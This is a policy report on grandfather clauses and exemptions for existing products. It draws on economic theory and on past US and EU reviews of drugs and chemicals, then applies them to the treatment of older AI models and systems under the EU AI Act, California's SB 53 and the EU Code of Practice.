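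The reference model can be one that has completed the full risk assessment or one that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The second option is a grandfather clause, although the signatory must know the old model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Unlike the FDA's rules, the Code seems to prevent long chains of exemptions, because a newer model that skipped part of the assessment should not qualify as a reference. If a reference model later loses its status, the signatory must find another or complete the steps it skipped.

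### One old model, four changes

In this example, a developer trains a model with $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and releases it in June 2025. Another company uses it in recruitment software that goes on sale before the EU's high-risk duties begin. The table shows what happens if someone changes the model or the software after the relevant cut-off date.

| Change | EU: significant change | EU: one-third of compute | SB 53: substantially modified | Code: similarly safe or safer |
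|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute | Ends the exemption if it significantly changes the software's design | Does not create a new provider | Depends on the developer's criteria | Lighter treatment ends if risk increases |
| Distilling into a smaller model | Probably ends it if the smaller model replaces the original | Unclear | Probably outside the law if below $10^{26}$ | Lighter treatment may continue |
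| Adding tools | Ends it if the design or purpose changes significantly | Outside the test | Depends on the developer's criteria | Lighter treatment can end |
| Using 1,000 times more compute per answer | Unclear | Outside the test | Probably outside the test | Lighter treatment ends if risk increases |

Fine-tuning with 1% of the original training compute takes $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The EU limit for another company modifying the model is $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, and that much compute would cost about $50 million at the price Pistillo and Villalobos quote for large training runs. But if the company cannot find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission instead sets the limit at a third of the $10^{25}$ threshold, or $3.3 \times 10^{24}$. A developer that keeps its figures secret can therefore subject its customers to a limit 15 times lower, though fine-tuning at 1% still falls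 below it.

The result also depends on who controls the model. If a customer fine-tunes it through the original developer's online service and never holds the weights, the Commission may treat the developer as having made the change. The model would then still count as the same one, however much compute the customer used.

**Distillation** trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can save up to about 90% of the compute, which would bring the student down to $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but well below the $10^{26}$ in California's SB 53. SB 53 counts later modifications to an earlier model towards the total, and a court might decide that distillation is such a modification, but the student is usually a separate set of weights.

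The European Commission has settled part of this question for the EU. A provider does not have to count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it must count the compute the teacher used to generate private training data, including data the provider later discarded. If the original developer makes the student model, it could count as the same model as the teacher under the Commission's broad idea of a lifecycle. If another company makes it, it is unclear whether that company has modified an old model, using a tenth of the original compute, or trained a new one.

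Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it and sells only the student. SB 53 would still treat the teacher as a frontier model because its definition does not depend on release, but the developer would have to publish a report only on deployment. In the EU, a model used internally counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a product sold to others. It is debatable whether training the product counts as such a use. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed covering every student whose teacher was above the threshold, which would close the gap but would also cover very small models.

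Tools such as web search or the ability to run code can change what a system does without additional training, so a test based on training compute does not detect them. If the recruitment software could search for applicants on social media, this would probably be a significant change in its design. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), an organisation that uses a general-purpose tool to build an agent that sifts CVs can itself become the provider of a high-risk system.

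A company also cannot avoid this by dividing the work between several programs. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat linked systems as one if together they serve a high-risk purpose. But a general coding agent with powerful tools might have no such purpose and still be dangerous.

**More computation per answer** lets a model try several approaches or reason for longer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can substitute for a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute, after which the gains usually level off, except in mathematics and coding. On that estimate, the distilled student could perform like a model trained with $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times the original's compute, while its official total stayed at $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The real gain would vary greatly by task, and the savings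 from distillation and longer reasoning may not simply combine. Each answer would also be far more expensive, which Pistillo and Villalobos thought might limit the model's use.

The Code's similarity test is better suited to these last two changes because it compares abilities and risks. If the student with tools and more computation scores higher than the reference model on a relevant cyberattack benchmark by more than a negligible margin, it no longer qualifies for lighter treatment. However, the developer has to run the benchmark with the tools and computation that customers will use. If it tests the student without tools and with only short answers, the student could look safer than its teacher.

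The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. To use that power on an old model, officials first have to learn that it has become more capable. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. Those discussions may therefore settle many of the unclear cases in the table, without public rulings like those that eventually defined what counts as a modification to a power plant.

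## Reasons for an exemption, and ways to end one

A modification test ends an exemption only when somebody changes the old item, so an owner who leaves it alone can keep the exemption for as long as the item lasts, unless the law ends it another way. The best way to end an exemption depends partly on why lawmakers granted it. Stavins finds that supporters of exemptions usually appeal to cost, fairness and politics.

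### The cost of changing what already exists

Building pollution controls into a new factory often costs less than adding them to an old one, where the owner may have to stop production, remove equipment and rebuild around the new device. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, adds that an old factory may already have some pollution controls, so a better device would prevent only the harm that the existing ones let through.

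In his example, a firm has a safety device that keeps the chance of an accident at 7%. The firm later learns how much harm an accident would do and must decide whether to buy a better device. The table adds the price of any new device to the expected harm.

| Harm from an accident | Better device | Cost of keeping the old device | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700,000 | Costs $20,000, cuts the chance to 5% | $49,000 | $55,000 |
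| $900,000 | Costs $22,000, cuts the chance to 4% | $63,000 | $58,000 |

If the harm is $700,000, society is better off letting the firm keep its old device. The table omits the price of that device because the firm can't recover the money whatever it does. Suppose a new firm has no device and faces a 12% chance of an accident. Its expected harm is $84,000. The $20,000 device would cut that to $35,000, so the law should require the firm to buy it. Total cost is lowest with a strict rule for the new firm and an exemption for the old one.

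The margin is small, though. If the harm were $700,000, the $22,000 device would also be the better purchase, and replacing the old device with it would cost $50,000 in total, only $1,000 more than keeping the old one.

Shavell then adds other costs. Let $C$ be the price of the new device, $T$ the cost of fitting it into an existing site, $S$ the resale value of the old device and $M$ the upkeep that the owner saves by scrapping it. If the new device cuts the chance of an accident from $p_0$ to $p_1$ and an accident does harm $H$, an exemption is worthwhile when

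$$C + T - S - M > (p_0 - p_1)H$$

In the $700,000 case, spending $9,000 on upkeep for the old device changes the decision from keeping it to replacing it, because replacement then costs a net $11,000 and prevents $14,000 of expected harm. In the $900,000 case, a fitting cost of $8,000 changes the decision from replacing the old device to keeping it. But if the firm is already renovating and fitting adds only $1,000, it should replace the old device.

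This is a good argument for ending exemptions at major renovations. Shavell also uses it to criticise the emissions test for power plants, because a renovation that leaves emissions unchanged may still be the cheapest time to install controls.

His argument covers only precautions that last, such as equipment, buildings and staff training. A firm can change how often it inspects a tank without wasting anything it bought earlier, so the same inspection rule should apply to old and new tanks. He also sees no case for an exemption under strict liability, because a firm that pays for whatever harm it causes can work out for itself whether a new device is worth buying.

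Many exemptions cover things built before any rule existed, so there may be no earlier precaution to preserve. If the existing factory has no device and faces the same 12% chance as the new one, the $20,000 device would prevent $49,000 of expected harm there too. An exemption would make sense only if fitting the device into the old building added more than $29,000 to its cost. Shavell accepts that the case for an exemption then depends on this extra cost.

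### Fairness and votes

Owners who obeyed the old law often say it is unfair to change the rules after they have invested. Kaplow (2003) replies in *Transition Policy* that this argument is circular. Owners can reasonably expect an exemption only if governments normally grant one, so their expectations cannot show whether granting exemptions is better than refusing them. Competitors who must meet the stricter standard may also consider the exemption unfair.

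A more practical version of the argument is that people will invest less if they fear the rules will tighten. They probably will, but Shavell doubts this is usually a loss. A firm that meets a safety standard does not pay for the harm it still causes, so too many firms tend to enter risky activities.

The political argument for an exemption is stronger, because a rule may not pass without one. Stavins notes that in the 1960s, California car owners successfully fought proposals to make them retrofit their cars. People who will buy a car in five years' time cannot organise in the same way, because they don't yet know they will be buyers. A rule that covers only new cars could still be much better than none.

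Kaplow accepts that relief can reduce opposition to a law, but doubts that it will reliably help good laws more than bad ones. If a law's benefits exceed its costs, the winners could compensate all the losers and still be better off, but governments may compensate only the losers with influence. The prospect of relief also encourages lobbying for special favours, because whoever wins one can hope for generous treatment when it ends.

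### Relief that people expect in advance

The main economic argument against exemptions is that people who expect one will take too much risk before the law changes. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that uncertainty about future law is much like other business risks, which governments normally leave people to manage. If a government always compensates flood victims, people will build too much on flood plains. In the same way, if it always exempts existing factories, firms will build too many factories whose products may turn out to be harmful.

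Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build. It will earn $140 million over its life if its product stays legal, but only $50 million if the government bans the product partway through. Ignoring interest, a firm that thinks a ban has probability $p$ expects to earn $140 - 90p$ million, so it will build only if $p$ is below about 44%. With a guaranteed exemption, the factory earns $140 million either way, and the firm will build even if it is certain a ban is coming.

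The ban would also keep out new competitors, so what began as relief from a loss can become a gain, as Kaplow notes.

He recognises that firms bear more risk without relief, but thinks private markets usually handle it better. A large company's shareholders can spread their money across many industries, and others can buy insurance. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, answers that insurance against legal change is mostly unavailable, because one new law causes losses for many policyholders at once. Shavell therefore concludes that new standards should be somewhat milder. This is a stronger reason to soften a rule for small owners than for companies with thousands of shareholders.

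The analysis also assumes that the government is right to change the law. If it bans a useful product by mistake, an exemption limits the damage. Kaplow doubts that a government could grant relief only for its bad reforms, since if it could identify them, it could choose not to adopt them.

Shavell answers that an exemption cannot distort a choice that firms were never free to make. If the old law required a firm to install a particular scrubber, the prospect of a future exemption could not have led it to choose a worse one. This argument is convincing for a factory that was already under a well-chosen standard. It is much weaker for a new technology that had no standard, because its makers chose their own precautions.

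### Bias towards old risks

Exemptions also affect which risks people face. Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, observes that US regulators usually set standards for old products but screen new ones. A company can keep selling an old product until the regulator proves it is too dangerous, but must prove a new product is safe enough before selling any.

This difference determines who pays for the evidence and who gains from delay. Huber gives the example of a pesticide that would need $20 million of tests but that its maker expects to earn only $19 million. Nobody will apply for approval, even if the pesticide is completely safe, and farmers will keep using an older product that may never have gone through the same tests.

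He argues that regulators should compare a new product with whatever it would replace. The law required the FDA to judge the sweetener aspartame by an absolute standard, so the agency could not approve it just for being safer than saccharin, a suspect sweetener that Congress had kept on sale with a special law.

Huber goes too far in claiming that new technologies are "almost uniformly safer" than those they replace. He gives several good examples but no systematic count, and the metal-on-metal hips in the previous section are a clear exception. His proposal does not depend on the claim, because a regulator that compares new products with old ones can be strict with those that are more dangerous and lenient with those that are safer.

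Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, object particularly to exemptions without significant limits. Owners have even more reason to keep old plants running if they can modernise them without meeting the new standards. Nash and Revesz conclude that fairness does not justify such exemptions, but their argument is consistent with a short exemption that gives owners time to adapt.

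### When people already suspected the harm

All these arguments change if the owners had reason to suspect a danger when they built or released the existing stock.

The factory with no safety device has a 12% chance of a $700,000 accident. Suppose fitting the $20,000 device later would require $40,000 of rebuilding, but leaving space for it during construction would cost only $3,000. If the owner leaves no space, compliance will cost $60,000 and prevent $49,000 of expected harm, so a regulator who considers only costs from then on will exempt the factory. An owner who leaves space will have to comply, because the device then costs only $20,000, and will pay $23,000 in total, while the exempt owner pays nothing.

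Leaving space would still have been better for society. If there was a 50% chance that the danger was real, spending the $3,000 would have saved an expected $14,500. Lawmakers could restore the incentive by basing the exemption on what compliance would have cost an owner who had prepared sensibly. They could also move the cut-off date back to the day of a clear public warning, so that anything built afterwards gets no exemption.

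The fairness argument is also weaker, since an owner who knew of the danger could expect a rule. But the political argument does not depend on what anyone knew. It may even grow stronger, because an industry that expands quickly despite the warnings will have more workers, customers and investors to defend it when legislators propose a rule.

Kaplow's argument applies most directly here. Firms that only suspect a danger can reduce their investment in proportion to its likelihood. In the $100 million factory example, a 5% chance of a ban lowers expected earnings to $135.5 million, so the firm still builds. Investors should therefore hesitate when they strongly suspect a danger, but a vague suspicion need not stop them from funding a promising technology.

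He also argues that if a product was harmful all along, the best policy may be to charge its maker for harm done both before and after the government acted. He would not charge for the earlier period if the product became harmful only because circumstances changed, as when a device interferes with a later invention. Charging for past harm is also difficult in practice, because the company may have closed or may owe more than it owns.

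Huber's concern about bias depends on whether the new versions are safer. If they are, regulating them strictly while exempting the old ones will prolong the suspected harm. If the danger grows as the technology improves, stricter rules for newer versions make more sense. The regulator needs information about the old versions to know which case applies.

### Deadlines, sales and buyouts

A *fixed sunset* is the simplest way to end an exemption. The EU AI Act uses one for older general-purpose models, whose providers have until August 2027 to comply. Owners know the date and can schedule the work for a convenient time. The regulator does not have to judge each case, but a single date will give some owners more time than they need and others too little.

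How long an exemption should last depends on how its costs and benefits change. Old power plants become more expensive to maintain while pollution controls improve, so Shavell thinks their exemption should have had a time limit. He sees less need for a time limit when a house stands 30 feet from the road and a new rule requires 50 feet. Moving the house will always be expensive, and the benefit will probably stay small.

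Unlike a sunset for existing items, a ban that starts in five years for all producers lets new factories open and sell the product in the meantime. Kaplow therefore ranks delay below an exemption for existing producers, if both give existing producers the same amount of relief. He generally prefers a slightly weaker rule that applies immediately over a full rule that applies later, because the last bit of strictness usually achieves the least.

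If the net benefit of each additional bit of strictness falls steadily to zero at the ideal level, a rule set at 90% of that level achieves

$$1 - (1 - 0.9)^2 = 99\%$$

of the total benefit. A delay that gives owners 10% relief loses about 10% of it.

**Lapse on sale or merger** lets the present owner keep the exemption but stops a buyer from acquiring it. In 1844 Parliament barred new issuers of banknotes in England. The last private bank still issuing them lost the right in 1921, when Lloyds took it over. This method suits an exemption meant to protect a particular owner's plans. It also prevents investors from buying old plants for their exemptions.

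However, the owner decides when to sell, and therefore when the exemption ends. If the exemption is worth $10 million to the present owner, a buyer whose better management would add $8 million to the plant's value cannot offer enough to make a sale worthwhile, so the plant stays with the less capable owner. Owners may also be able to avoid the rule by selling shares in the company instead of the plant, unless the law treats a change of control as a sale.

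A government can also pay owners to retire old items. For a hazardous product, Kaplow ranks compensation above an exemption because production stops immediately. But investors who expect compensation, like those who expect an exemption, will take less care over what they build.

Germany's first auction for closing hard-coal plants, in 2020, paid about €317 million to retire 4.8 gigawatts, or roughly €66,000 per megawatt. One of the winning plants, Moorburg in Hamburg, had opened in 2015, when the harm from coal was already well known. An auction keeps the price down because owners compete to close, but it pays owners of recent plants as well as those who built before the harm was a concern. A government could exclude plants built after a warning date, but their owners would then have no reason to volunteer to close them.

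A sunset, a sale or a buyout can end an exemption without anyone finding out how dangerous each old item is. A compulsory review of each item is slower and more expensive, but it can keep the good items and remove the bad ones. Two attempts at such a review in the United States, one for drugs and one for chemicals, had very different results.

### The review of drugs approved before 1962

From 1938, US drug companies had to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. In 1962 Congress also required substantial evidence of effectiveness. It applied this requirement to drugs the agency had cleared since 1938 as well, after a two-year grace period.

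The FDA did not have enough staff to review thousands of drugs, so in 1966 it asked the National Academy of Sciences to do the first assessment. The academy divided the work among 30 panels of experts, who considered each use a manufacturer claimed for its drug. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the panels examined about 16,500 claims for 4,000 drugs. They found that 70% of the claims lacked substantial evidence and only 434 drugs were effective for every claimed use.

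Those were opinions, and the FDA still had to act on them. Manufacturers could keep selling a drug while they disputed the agency's decision, so they gained from delay. Health groups sued over the slow pace, and in 1972 a federal court ordered the FDA to follow a timetable.

The Supreme Court removed another obstacle in *Hynson*. Manufacturers had argued that the FDA must hold a full hearing before withdrawing any approval. The court held that the agency could withdraw approval without a hearing if the company failed to produce adequate and well-controlled studies.

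By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of the 3,443 products in its tally effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 still pending. The review was slow for patients taking drugs that didn't work, but in about 18 years it had settled 95% of the products. Nearly a third of those had failed.

The FDA began a similar review of non-prescription drugs in 1972. It organised the work by active ingredient, which was sensible for a market with hundreds of thousands of products. But many products could stay on sale until the agency issued a final standard. The review was still unfinished in 2020, when Congress replaced the procedure with a faster one.

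### Chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify EPA before making a new chemical. Chemicals already in use went on an inventory. It was first published in 1979 and listed about 62,000 chemicals. Their makers could keep selling them without giving the agency any safety tests.

EPA could order tests only after showing that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and many people were exposed. The agency often needed data to show either of these, and it had to issue a separate regulation for each order. According to the US Government Accountability Office, over roughly three decades EPA required testing for fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3%, and restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

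Asbestos was one of the five, and its dangers were hardly in doubt. EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses and issued it in 1989. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. The maker of an old product could win simply because the regulator's evidence was incomplete, which is the difference Huber described.

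Congress rewrote the law in June 2016. EPA can now order tests more easily, and it judges whether a chemical presents an unreasonable risk without considering the cost of controlling it. The agency had to start evaluating ten chemicals within six months, and at least 20 high-priority ones by the end of 2019. It has three years to finish each evaluation, with a possible six-month extension, and then normally two years to issue any restrictions.

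EPA finished only one of the first ten evaluations by the extended deadline of June 2020. It published the other nine by January 2021, but the asbestos evaluation covered only one type of asbestos. EPA did not finish a second part until November 2024. By the end of 2024, more than eight years after the reform, it had issued final restrictions for five of the ten substances.

At the legal minimum of 20 evaluations every three and a half years, EPA would also need about 7,000 years to evaluate the 40,655 chemicals it counted as active in 2019. Most of them probably do not need a full evaluation, but the agency still has to find out which ones do.

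The 2016 law dealt much faster with chemicals that nobody was using. It required companies to tell EPA which chemicals they had made, imported or processed in the previous ten years. By February 2019, less than three years after the law passed, companies had reported 47% of the 86,228 chemicals on the inventory. EPA classed the other 45,573 as inactive, and a company must notify the agency before using one again. This process checked only whether chemicals were in use and did not assess their safety.

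### Chemicals in Europe

The European Union had also tried having public authorities review old chemicals. Under a 1993 regulation, it chose 141 priority substances and assigned national governments to assess them. Progress was slow, and in 2007 the EU replaced this system with REACH, which moved the work to companies.

Under REACH, anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply safety data. The amount of data rises with the tonnage. For chemicals already on the market, the EU set three deadlines:

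| Deadline | Yearly amount per company |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more, and smaller amounts of some especially hazardous chemicals |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

A company that missed its deadline could no longer legally make or import the chemical in those amounts. Companies making the same chemical had to share data from animal tests, which reduced costs and the number of animals used.

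Companies had registered 21,551 substances by the last deadline, according to the European Chemicals Agency. They had pre-registered about 143,000 in 2008 to qualify for the later deadlines. The difference is a poor measure of how many chemicals left the market, because pre-registration was free and many companies did it as a precaution.

The EU collected data on over 20,000 chemicals in 11 years, about 100 times as many as the US EPA had ordered tests for in three decades. However, a chemical can be registered without an official having judged it safe. The law originally required the EU's chemicals agency to check only 5% of the files in each tonnage band. After the agency found that many files were missing data, the EU raised the requirement to 20% in 2020.

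### Why some reviews finished

Reviews with firm deadlines set by Congress or the EU all moved faster than those under the 1976 chemicals law, which set no deadline for working through the inventory. Deadlines mattered most when missing them had consequences for the company. Manufacturers could keep selling their chemicals when EPA missed its deadlines after 2016, but a company that missed a REACH deadline lost the right to sell.

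Companies also have better access to the evidence than regulators. They know what is in their products, who buys them and what earlier tests found. If companies have to supply the data, thousands of them can work at once, while a regulator can assess only a few chemicals at a time. The regulator then needs enough staff to check the results, because a company that pays for its own tests has a reason to present them favourably.

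How each program treated products that nobody defended made the largest difference. Under the 1976 law, a chemical that nobody studied stayed on the market. In the drug review, a manufacturer without proper studies could lose its approval, and under REACH, an unregistered chemical could no longer be sold after the deadline. Both approaches let regulators spend their time on products that somebody thought worth defending.

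This default will also remove some useful products. A cheap old drug or chemical may be safe and valuable to a small group of people but earn too little to pay for the tests, as with Huber's pesticide. REACH reduced the problem by requiring less data for smaller amounts. A government could also pay for some of the tests, much as the US Orphan Drug Act subsidises the approval of drugs for rare diseases.

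## How AI laws treat systems and models already on the market

The EU AI Act sets deadlines for some AI already on the market and gives the rest an open-ended exemption. Providers, the companies that develop AI and offer it under their own names, must make older general-purpose models and older generative systems comply by fixed dates. Most older high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, have no deadline. These rules are in Article 111 of the Act, which the EU amended in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

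### Who gets a deadline

| Already on the market | Cut-off date | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until a significant design change |
| High-risk systems meant for public authorities | Same two dates | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
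| Parts of the EU's large border, visa and criminal-records databases | 2 August 2027 | Must comply by 31 December 2030 |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
| Systems that generate audio, images, video or text | 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output by 2 December 2026 |

Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators of an older high-risk system only if the system's design undergoes "significant changes" on or after the cut-off date. This condition appears in both the old and new wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu shows side by side.

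The word "operators" makes this exemption broader than it may look. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the term covers importers, distributors and *deployers* (organisations that use an AI system in their work) as well as providers. An employer that starts using an exempt hiring system in 2032 is therefore exempt too. It would not have to assign trained people to oversee the system, as the Act otherwise requires, although that duty is unrelated to how the software was built.

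The exemption for existing general-purpose models is temporary. Those released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while newer ones must comply from release. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepted that providers need not retrain older models, or reconstruct information about their training data, where this is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden. Providers must disclose and justify any such gaps.

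A developer that replaces its main model every few months may withdraw everything it released before August 2025 before the two-year deadline arrives, and those models would presumably never need the paperwork. The deadline will matter most for older models that stay popular.

The deadline for marking synthetic content is much shorter. Providers of generative systems have to mark this content in a way that software can detect. A system launched on 1 August 2026 has four months to comply, while one launched on 3 August had to comply from the first day. Lawmakers explained in recital 38 of the amending regulation, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, that they wanted to give existing providers time to adapt without disrupting the market. The four months were still running in early October 2026, so the rule could not yet be judged by its enforcement against older systems.

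### How the delay moved the cut-off date

The EU originally planned to apply its high-risk rules to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of those dates, and postponed both. Article 111 now ties the cut-off for existing systems to the date when the high-risk rules start to apply instead of a fixed day, so the cut-off moved as well.

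| | Listed uses | Regulated products |
|---|---|---|
| Original start of the rules | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| New start of the rules | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay to the rules | 16 months | 12 months |
| Original cut-off for the exemption | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| New cut-off for the exemption | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Delay to the cut-off | 16 months | 24 months |

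For regulated products, the amendment postponed the exemption's cut-off date by twice as long as it postponed the rules. Under the original text, a company that launched an AI diagnostic device in January 2027 would have had to comply with the high-risk duties about seven months later. Under the amended text, the device is exempt as long as its design does not change significantly.

The effect on the exempt stock depends on how quickly companies launch new systems. Suppose there were 1,000 types of high-risk system for listed uses on the market on 2 August 2026, their number grows by 50% a year and none is withdrawn. By the new cut-off date there would be

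$$1{,}000 \times 1.5^{16/12} \approx 1{,}717$$

The delay would therefore exempt 717 types that would otherwise have had to comply from launch. With the same starting number and growth rate, the 24-month delay for regulated products would raise the exempt stock to 2,250. These numbers are only illustrative, because the EU has no count of high-risk systems on the market.

Redesigns will reduce the exempt stock further. If companies withdraw or significantly redesign 30% of the remaining exempt types each year, 17% of the original types will still be exempt after five years. At 10% a year, 59% will be. Software usually changes quickly, which suggests the higher rate, but the exemption gives companies a reason to delay large changes or split them into small ones.

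The EU left the deadline for public authorities' systems at 2 August 2030, so the delay shortened the period between cut-off and deadline from four years to 32 months for listed uses and 24 months for products. More public-sector systems will qualify for the exemption, but none will keep it longer than under the original Act.

Article 111 refers to the date on which "Chapter III" applies, but different parts of that chapter start to apply on different dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, interprets the phrase as the date for the relevant category of high-risk system, which also fits lawmakers' explanation in the recitals. On that reading, a company has to classify its system before it can tell which cut-off applies. For example, a system launched in March 2028 would be exempt if it were a product system, but not if it fell under the listed uses.

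### One unit before the date, 10,000 after it

The EU exempts high-risk AI systems by type and model, which is more generous than the unit-by-unit exemption for the boilers at the start of this report. According to recital 39, a company that lawfully put "at least one individual unit" of a system on the EU market before the cut-off can keep selling other units of the same type and model "without any additional obligations, requirements or the need for additional certification".

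Suppose a company makes a device for detecting cheating in exams, one of the Act's listed uses. It sells one device to a university on 1 December 2027 and another 10,000 identical devices over the following years. A competitor starts selling a very similar device on 2 December 2027 and also sells 10,000.

| | Exempt if each unit counts separately | Exempt under recital 39 |
|---|---|---|
| First company | 1 of 10,001 | 10,001 of 10,001 |
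| Competitor | 0 of 10,000 | 0 of 10,000 |

If it costs €500,000 to bring a design into compliance, the competitor has to recover €50 on each device, while the first company has nothing to recover. Customers who look only at price will tend to choose the exempt device. The formula for the exempt share at the start of the report assumed that nothing could join the exempt group after the cut-off. Here the cut-off fixes only the number of exempt *types*, so the number of exempt units and their share of sales can grow every year.

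If the first company significantly redesigns its device after selling 4,000, the remaining 6,000 must comply. The 4,000 already in use probably stay exempt if nobody alters them, but they would lose the exemption if the company installed the new design on them through a software update.

Many AI systems have no separate units because customers use them over the internet. Counting by type removes the need to decide whether each new customer of an online hiring service receives a new system. It also lets the service keep adding customers in 2035 under the same exemption that covered its first.

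There is a reasonable case for treating identical goods alike, because otherwise a manufacturer would need two sets of paperwork for one design, and a buyer could not tell by looking at a device which rules applied to it. But the EU does not usually accept this reasoning for physical products. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, the law firm Cooley described it in *EU AI Act* (2025) as a significant departure from the approach to hardware.

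#### A recital does not bind

Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not legally binding. In *Nilsson* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice held that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the articles.

Article 111 covers systems "that have been placed on the market" and does not mention types, models or first units. The Act defines placing on the market as "the first making available of an AI system". If "an AI system" means a design, the article and the recital are consistent. If it means each individual copy, as it normally would in EU product law, the 10,000 later devices are new and the recital contradicts the article.

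No court can have settled this yet, since the first cut-off is more than a year away. National authorities will probably follow the recital, because lawmakers stated their intention clearly. But if a competitor or a rejected exam candidate persuaded a court that each device counts separately, the company in the example would have thousands of uncertified products in use.

The recital also requires the first unit to have been on the market *lawfully*, a word that is not in Article 111. The scope of this condition is unclear. If a developer broke data protection law while training a hiring system, the first unit might fail the condition, and all later units would also lose their exemption.

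### Rules that old systems still have to follow

Systems covered by the high-risk exemption are still subject to the Act's prohibitions. Most of these have applied since 2 February 2025, including bans on social scoring and some kinds of manipulation. The official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

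The new bans cover both supply and use. A business that uses an app to make such images will break the law even if the app dates from 2024. The provider's position is a little less clear, because it first made the app available before the ban existed. But lawmakers limited recital 39's generous definition of a first unit to the high-risk exemption, so each new copy the provider supplies could still count as a new placing on the market. The bans also cover a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and it lacks reasonable safeguards, so providers of older generators have a reason to add safeguards before December.

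EU rules on personal data, consumer protection and product safety still apply to systems exempt from the Act. A job applicant rejected by an exempt system can still ask what data the employer held and sue for discrimination. But the applicant loses the evidence that the Act would have required the provider to create, such as technical documentation and records of how it checked the training data for bias.

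A system's exemption may not cover the developer of the model inside it. If the company selling a hiring system is exempt but the system uses a general-purpose model released in 2026, the model's developer still has to document the model. After August 2027, developers also have to document older models that are still on the market.

It is less certain whether an exempt high-risk system has to follow the Act's ordinary transparency rules. If an older hiring system interviews applicants through a chatbot, for example, those rules would normally require the provider to make sure applicants know they are dealing with a machine. SRD Rechtsanwälte describes the exemption as covering the high-risk duties, so this requirement would still apply. But under Article 111, "this Regulation", meaning the whole Act, applies to older high-risk systems only after a significant change, which would exempt the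 chatbot from the transparency rules too. The narrower reading of the exemption makes more sense, since it would be odd to hold a high-risk chatbot to a lower standard than a harmless one.

The largest gap may be in what regulators know. The EU keeps no list of exempt AI systems, although it required one for existing boilers. Providers must register new high-risk systems for listed uses in an EU database, but they don't have to register exempt ones. An authority that wants to know how many exempt hiring systems are in use will therefore have to make its own inquiries, and it may learn of a particular system only after someone complains.

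During the negotiations, the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register systems that were meant for a listed use but that the companies had concluded were not high-risk. The EU's board of data protection authorities and its data protection supervisor objected that this would encourage companies to claim the exception without good reason (EDPB and EDPS 2026). The final regulation kept the requirement but shortened the registration form. The EU will therefore have a list of these systems, but not of the high-risk systems that are exempt because of their age.

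### The argument over the exemption

The critics worried most that a temporary delay would produce a permanent exemption. Soares (2026) interviewed several of them for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* in April 2026, while Parliament and the national governments were negotiating. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision "a loophole". Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, said that hiring software, for example, "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" if it went on sale before December 2027.

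Lagodinsky and Bram Vranken, of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, also expected companies to rush risky systems onto the market before the deadline. Companies have an incentive to do this, and acting on it costs them far less than acting on a similar incentive cost China's refrigerant producers, because under recital 39 a single early sale can exempt an unlimited number of later ones.

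The exemption is less useful to a company that needs to keep changing its product. If a company's hiring system relies on another developer's language model and that developer withdraws the model in 2029, the company would have to replace it, which could easily count as a significant design change. The incentive to rush is strongest for products that can stay the same for years, such as software inside a medical device or a simple scoring program. The interviews took place more than a year before the cut-off, so they are evidence that companies had an incentive to rush, but not that any did.

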